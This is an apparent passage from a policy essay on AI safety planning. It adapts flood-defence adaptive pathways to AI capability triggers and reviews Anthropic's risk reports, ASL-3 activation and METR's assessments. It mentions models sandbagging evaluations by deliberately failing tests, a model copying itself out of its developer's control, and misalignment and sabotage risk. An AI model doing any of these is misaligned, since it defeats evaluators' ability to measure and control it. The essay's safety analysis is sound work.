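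Modeling what a plan would achieve is harder than handling uncertainty about how fast AI will improve. Analysts can handle that uncertainty by running a model across the whole range of possible values, as an early study of carbon taxes and subsidies, which Mogensen and Thorstad describe, did with 1,611 combinations of uncertain values. Engineers know what happens to Lake Mead when they release less water from Lake Powell, but nobody has comparable knowledge of what a power to suspend AI development would do in the third month of a takeoff, or whether officials would use it.

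Until someone builds such a model, a planning team can do a rough version by hand. People who disagree about takeoff can each score the same few plans in the same set of futures, without saying how likely each future is. If their scores favor the same plan, the team can adopt it without settling the disagreement about takeoff. If not, they can check whether the disagreement over plans comes from the scores or from the unstated probabilities, and work on that.

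## Keeping an exclusion under test

Plan C, the mixed plan in the illustration, does well only if its triggers work in time. The same is true of any plan that relies on an exclusion for now and changes course if the exclusion starts to fail. Such a plan needs signposts to watch (as in assumption-based planning), a response agreed on beforehand, a trigger for starting it, and enough time to carry it out.

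### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Flood planners have a lot of practice at this. In the early 2010s, Dutch researchers developed a method called dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners estimate the conditions under which each measure would stop being good enough, and link the measures into several possible sequences. They begin with measures that keep later options open, and move to the next when the current one is about to become inadequate. A British government publication, *Evidence to support an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management*, calls Thames Estuary 2100 a world-leading example of such a plan in use.

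The Thames Estuary 2100 plan dates from 2012 and benefits 1.42 million people, according to the Environment Agency's *Thames Estuary 2100 (TE2100) monitoring reviews*. It covers the Thames Barrier, eight other major barriers and over 330 km of walls and embankments. Nobody knew how far the sea would rise by 2100, and large defences are expensive and hard to undo. The planners therefore drew up four packages of measures, each of which they can speed up or slow down depending on sea level. Canada in Changing Climate's *Managing uncertainty in the appraisal of adaptation options for addressing sea-level rise* stresses that the planners had to define the decision points before the effects of climate change arrived.

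Planners find a decision point by taking the water level at which they will need the new defence and subtracting the rise they expect while they plan and build it, as *Adapting flood risk management for an uncertain future* shows. If a wall has to be higher once the sea has risen 40 cm, the sea rises 1 cm a year, and the work takes 15 years, the decision is due at 25 cm. If the sea starts rising 2 cm a year, the decision is due at 10 cm, and an agency that waits for 25 cm will finish more than seven years late.

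The Environment Agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. In its 2021 review, the agency found that sea-level rise had accelerated over the last few decades and that defences were deteriorating faster. It has also learned that upgrades will take "significantly longer" than it thought, according to its page for the *Thames Estuary 2100 Adaptation Pathway Project*. So it had been too optimistic about both the threat and how quickly it could complete upgrades. It can still bring work forward or switch to another pathway, which would be much harder with a single fixed design.

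### Where to set the trigger

The sea rises by roughly similar amounts each year, so a flood planner can set the decision point a fixed distance below the danger. Many measures of AI ability grow by doubling, so the trigger has to be a fraction of the dangerous level:

trigger = dangerous level × 2^(−T/d)

Here T is the time the response takes and d is the doubling time. *TasteVal* found that AI's efficiency at choosing experiments has recently doubled every three months. If the watched ability grows at that pace and the response takes a year, the ability will double four times during the response, so the trigger must be one sixteenth of the dangerous level. A government that waits until AI reaches half the dangerous level has three months left.

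| Doubling time | Trigger if the response takes 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 74% | 55% | 30% |
| 3.5 months | 55% | 30% | 9% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 2 months | 35% | 13% | 2% |

The response time has to include the time it takes to notice that the ability has passed the trigger and to decide what to do. If a regulator tests models every three months, the ability could pass the trigger the day after a test and go unnoticed until the next one. Allowing for that delay of up to three months moves the trigger in the example from one sixteenth to one thirty-second of the dangerous level. Nobody knows the dangerous level exactly, and if it is half what the planners assumed, they have one doubling, or three months, less to respond.

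A trigger this low goes off while AI still looks harmless, and it will produce false alarms. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, warns that false alarms damage credibility and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed ones let harm build up unnoticed. One solution is to split the response, spending the first eight months on cheap preparation, such as hiring staff and drafting rules, and the last four on expensive restrictions. Only the preparation then has to start at one sixteenth of the dangerous level, and the restrictions can wait until AI reaches 40% of it.

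Shortening the response time also helps. A government that has already passed the law and trained the staff might need only a month to respond, and could then set its trigger at 79%.

Mengesha credits Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind with clear internal triggers, but finds that each policy covers one company and treats each kind of hazard separately. For example, no policy has an agreed response to a model that copies itself out of its developer's control but then fails to improve itself. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers and government agencies would file their "if-then" plans in advance, perhaps with a bond they would lose if they failed to act. Companies would probably resist, since a published commitment limits what they can do later. But without something like it, a regulator might find out only in an emergency that its response depends on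 a cloud provider that has made no preparations.

### The exclusion inside every trigger

A plan with a trigger still depends on excluding the possibility that change will happen too fast for the response. In the example, the planners assume that the ability will not double more than four times in the year after it reaches the trigger. People can check this assumption against measurements every few months, but it can still be wrong.

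AI has already progressed faster than one reasonable assumption allowed. METR originally found that AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, measured by how long a human would need, doubled about every seven months. METR (2026) reported in January that it had since grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling every three and a half months. A planner who trusted the original figure and needed a year to respond would have set the trigger at 30% of the dangerous level. At the faster pace, that leaves only six months to respond. METR's note also suggests that many people overstate how precise these measurements are, which is another reason to leave a margin.

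AI could also go from below the trigger to above the dangerous level in a single generation. The continuity assumption excludes this, but Anthropic lists it among the limitations of its own safety case. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) warns, under the heading of misalignment, that relevant abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

The response may be slower than planned, as the Environment Agency discovered. This is the easiest weakness to fix because a government, though it can't rehearse a year of AI progress, can rehearse suspending a company's work and time how long it takes.

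Planners can watch the pace as well as the level, and recalculate the trigger whenever the doubling time changes. They would have to do this far more often than flood planners, because an ability that doubles every three months would grow about a millionfold between two of the Environment Agency's five-year checks. Their plan would still exclude a very fast takeoff, because people also need time to respond to a change of pace. That scenario still calls for hedges prepared in advance.

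### Showing that a model cannot do the harm

AI companies make a narrower kind of exclusion each time they release a model, often by arguing that the model could not do a certain kind of harm even if it, or someone using it, tried. If this inability argument is correct, it hardly matters whether the model has bad intentions or whether its safeguards work.

To support the argument, testers have the model attempt the harmful task, or a safe substitute for it, many times. If its true success rate is p, the chance that it fails all n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so statisticians take 3/n as the 95% upper bound on the success rate when no attempt succeeds. The bound is 1% after 300 attempts without a success and 0.01% after 30,000.

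Even a low bound on a model's success rate may not be reassuring. If a model succeeds 1% of the time, an attacker who can try 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If a million people a day ask a model for something dangerous and it succeeds 0.01% of the time, about 100 of them get it each day.

The attempts also have to be independent. Suppose testers run 30 different tasks ten times each. If the model nearly always does the same thing when a task is repeated, the testers have learned about as much as they would from 30 attempts, and the bound is closer to 10% than to 1%.

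The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model shows its full ability. Real attackers may have better tools, more patience or more expertise than the testers. A model might also recognise a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is sandbagging, and that a sandbagging model would succeed half the time in real use. That alone gives an expected success rate of 2.5%, and further tests can't reduce it, because a sandbagging model would fail them all.

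Inability arguments get harder to make as models improve. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to find an upper limit on what the model could do. METR could not find one because the model solved too many of the tasks, including some that no public model METR had tested had solved. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it made poor choices in more open-ended research. That judgement is sensible, but it is based on a few observed weaknesses, and the 3/n rule cannot quantify it.

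Anthropic had the same trouble with its own tests. According to the security blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), its best tests of automated AI research had saturated by August, meaning models scored too high for the tests to show what they couldn't do. When METR (2026) assessed the next model, Mythos 5.1, it relied mainly on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

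### When a company can no longer rule a danger out

In May 2025 Anthropic became the first major developer to strengthen its safeguards because it could no longer make an inability argument. Its policy required its third level of protection, ASL-3, for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that its new model, Claude Opus 4, could do this, but it applied ASL-3 because it could not clearly rule it out the way it had for every earlier model. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, telling TIME that someone could try to synthesise something like COVID, and that "our modeling suggests that this might be possible".

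This worked much as an adaptive plan should. Anthropic acted on doubt about whether the model was safe, which comes earlier than proof that it is dangerous. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing early, while its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need the protections. The response was narrow, mainly blocking extended help with making such weapons and making the model harder to steal. It was also reversible, because Anthropic reserved the right to remove the protections if Opus 4 turned out to be below the threshold. In the same decision, Anthropic ruled out any need for the next level of protection.

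OpenAI did much the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer. The company had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice create severe biological harm, but rated it "high" as a precaution and turned on the safeguards for that rating.

Later events give these precautions some support. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October 2026 that the company had seen worrying results in trials of how much its models help with biology, and had blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons (reproduced in Mowshowitz 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). But the security blog post reports that Anthropic found an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, and revised an earlier risk rating for the worse. A company that responds to a failed exclusion by adding safeguards has to check those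 safeguards too.

The next exclusion to weaken was about AI research. Anthropic's policy required a written case for any model that crossed a threshold called AI R&D-4. The case had to identify the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explain what the company had done about them. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but acknowledged that a crossing was becoming hard to rule out with confidence. As in 2025, doubt was enough to trigger the response, which this time was a published report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

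Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the policy. The new version promised regular risk reports covering all its deployed models and a published list of safety goals. The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had abandoned its commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility has some value when nobody knows what the next model will be like, but a company that keeps its options open gives up the benefit of deciding how to respond before it is under pressure. Mengesha also notes that Anthropic allows itself to lower the safeguards it requires if another developer passes the same threshold without them.

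The commitment to protect against biological weapons probably lasted better than the commitment to slow down because filtering questions about pathogens inconveniences a few customers, while slowing down affects the whole business. In its August report, Anthropic also changed the thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to change a threshold, but anyone whose plan depends on one should record the old value and check new models against it as well as the new one.

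Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents in which models misbehaved. It is good that they slowed down, but a trigger is meant to make people act before an incident happens.

### What METR could confirm

Anthropic has renewed its exclusion of catastrophic sabotage several times since October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) put the risk from the company's summer 2025 models at "very low, but not fully negligible". By August 2026 the company had raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". METR has agreed with the overall conclusion every time, but its reasons show how far each renewal can be relied on.

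Some of those reasons became available only after release. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic about the risk from automated research based on the evidence in the company's February report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key area of research. In its review of the sabotage report for the same model, METR (2026) likewise drew some of its confidence from weeks of public use without a major incident. This evidence is real, but it arrives too late to inform the decision to release the model, and a model that a company uses only internally has no such public record.

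The October 2026 review by Jurkovic and colleagues at METR covers Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and its success in training the models to behave well. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of the report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

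Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it, but made no redactions, and the conclusions did not change. These limits justify some caution about the agreement, but they give little reason to discount the criticism, because Anthropic could have blocked it.

The reason for the agreement matters more to a planner than the agreement itself. An exclusion that rests on models' limited abilities weakens with each generation, and Anthropic's other grounds are not yet strong enough to replace that one. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) already relied partly on limited abilities, and the models have improved a great deal since. A finding that the risk is low should therefore expire, probably no later than the next major model. Cotra thinks it is hard to put a confident limit on the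 risk even over a period of months.

METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic was much more thorough. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers, so outsiders have to take much of the reasoning on trust (*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were very unsure how to combine it.

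That uncertainty affects the trigger itself. METR, for example, had doubts about whether the July models were still below Anthropic's early warning threshold. A trigger does little good if well-informed people with access to the data can't tell whether a model has reached it, so a plan also needs a rule for disputed cases. Anthropic used a reasonable one in May 2025, when it applied the stronger safeguards because it couldn't show that the model was below the threshold. The same rule is much more expensive when the response is to stop training than when it is to filter questions about pathogens, so companies and governments should agree on it before a model is in dispute.
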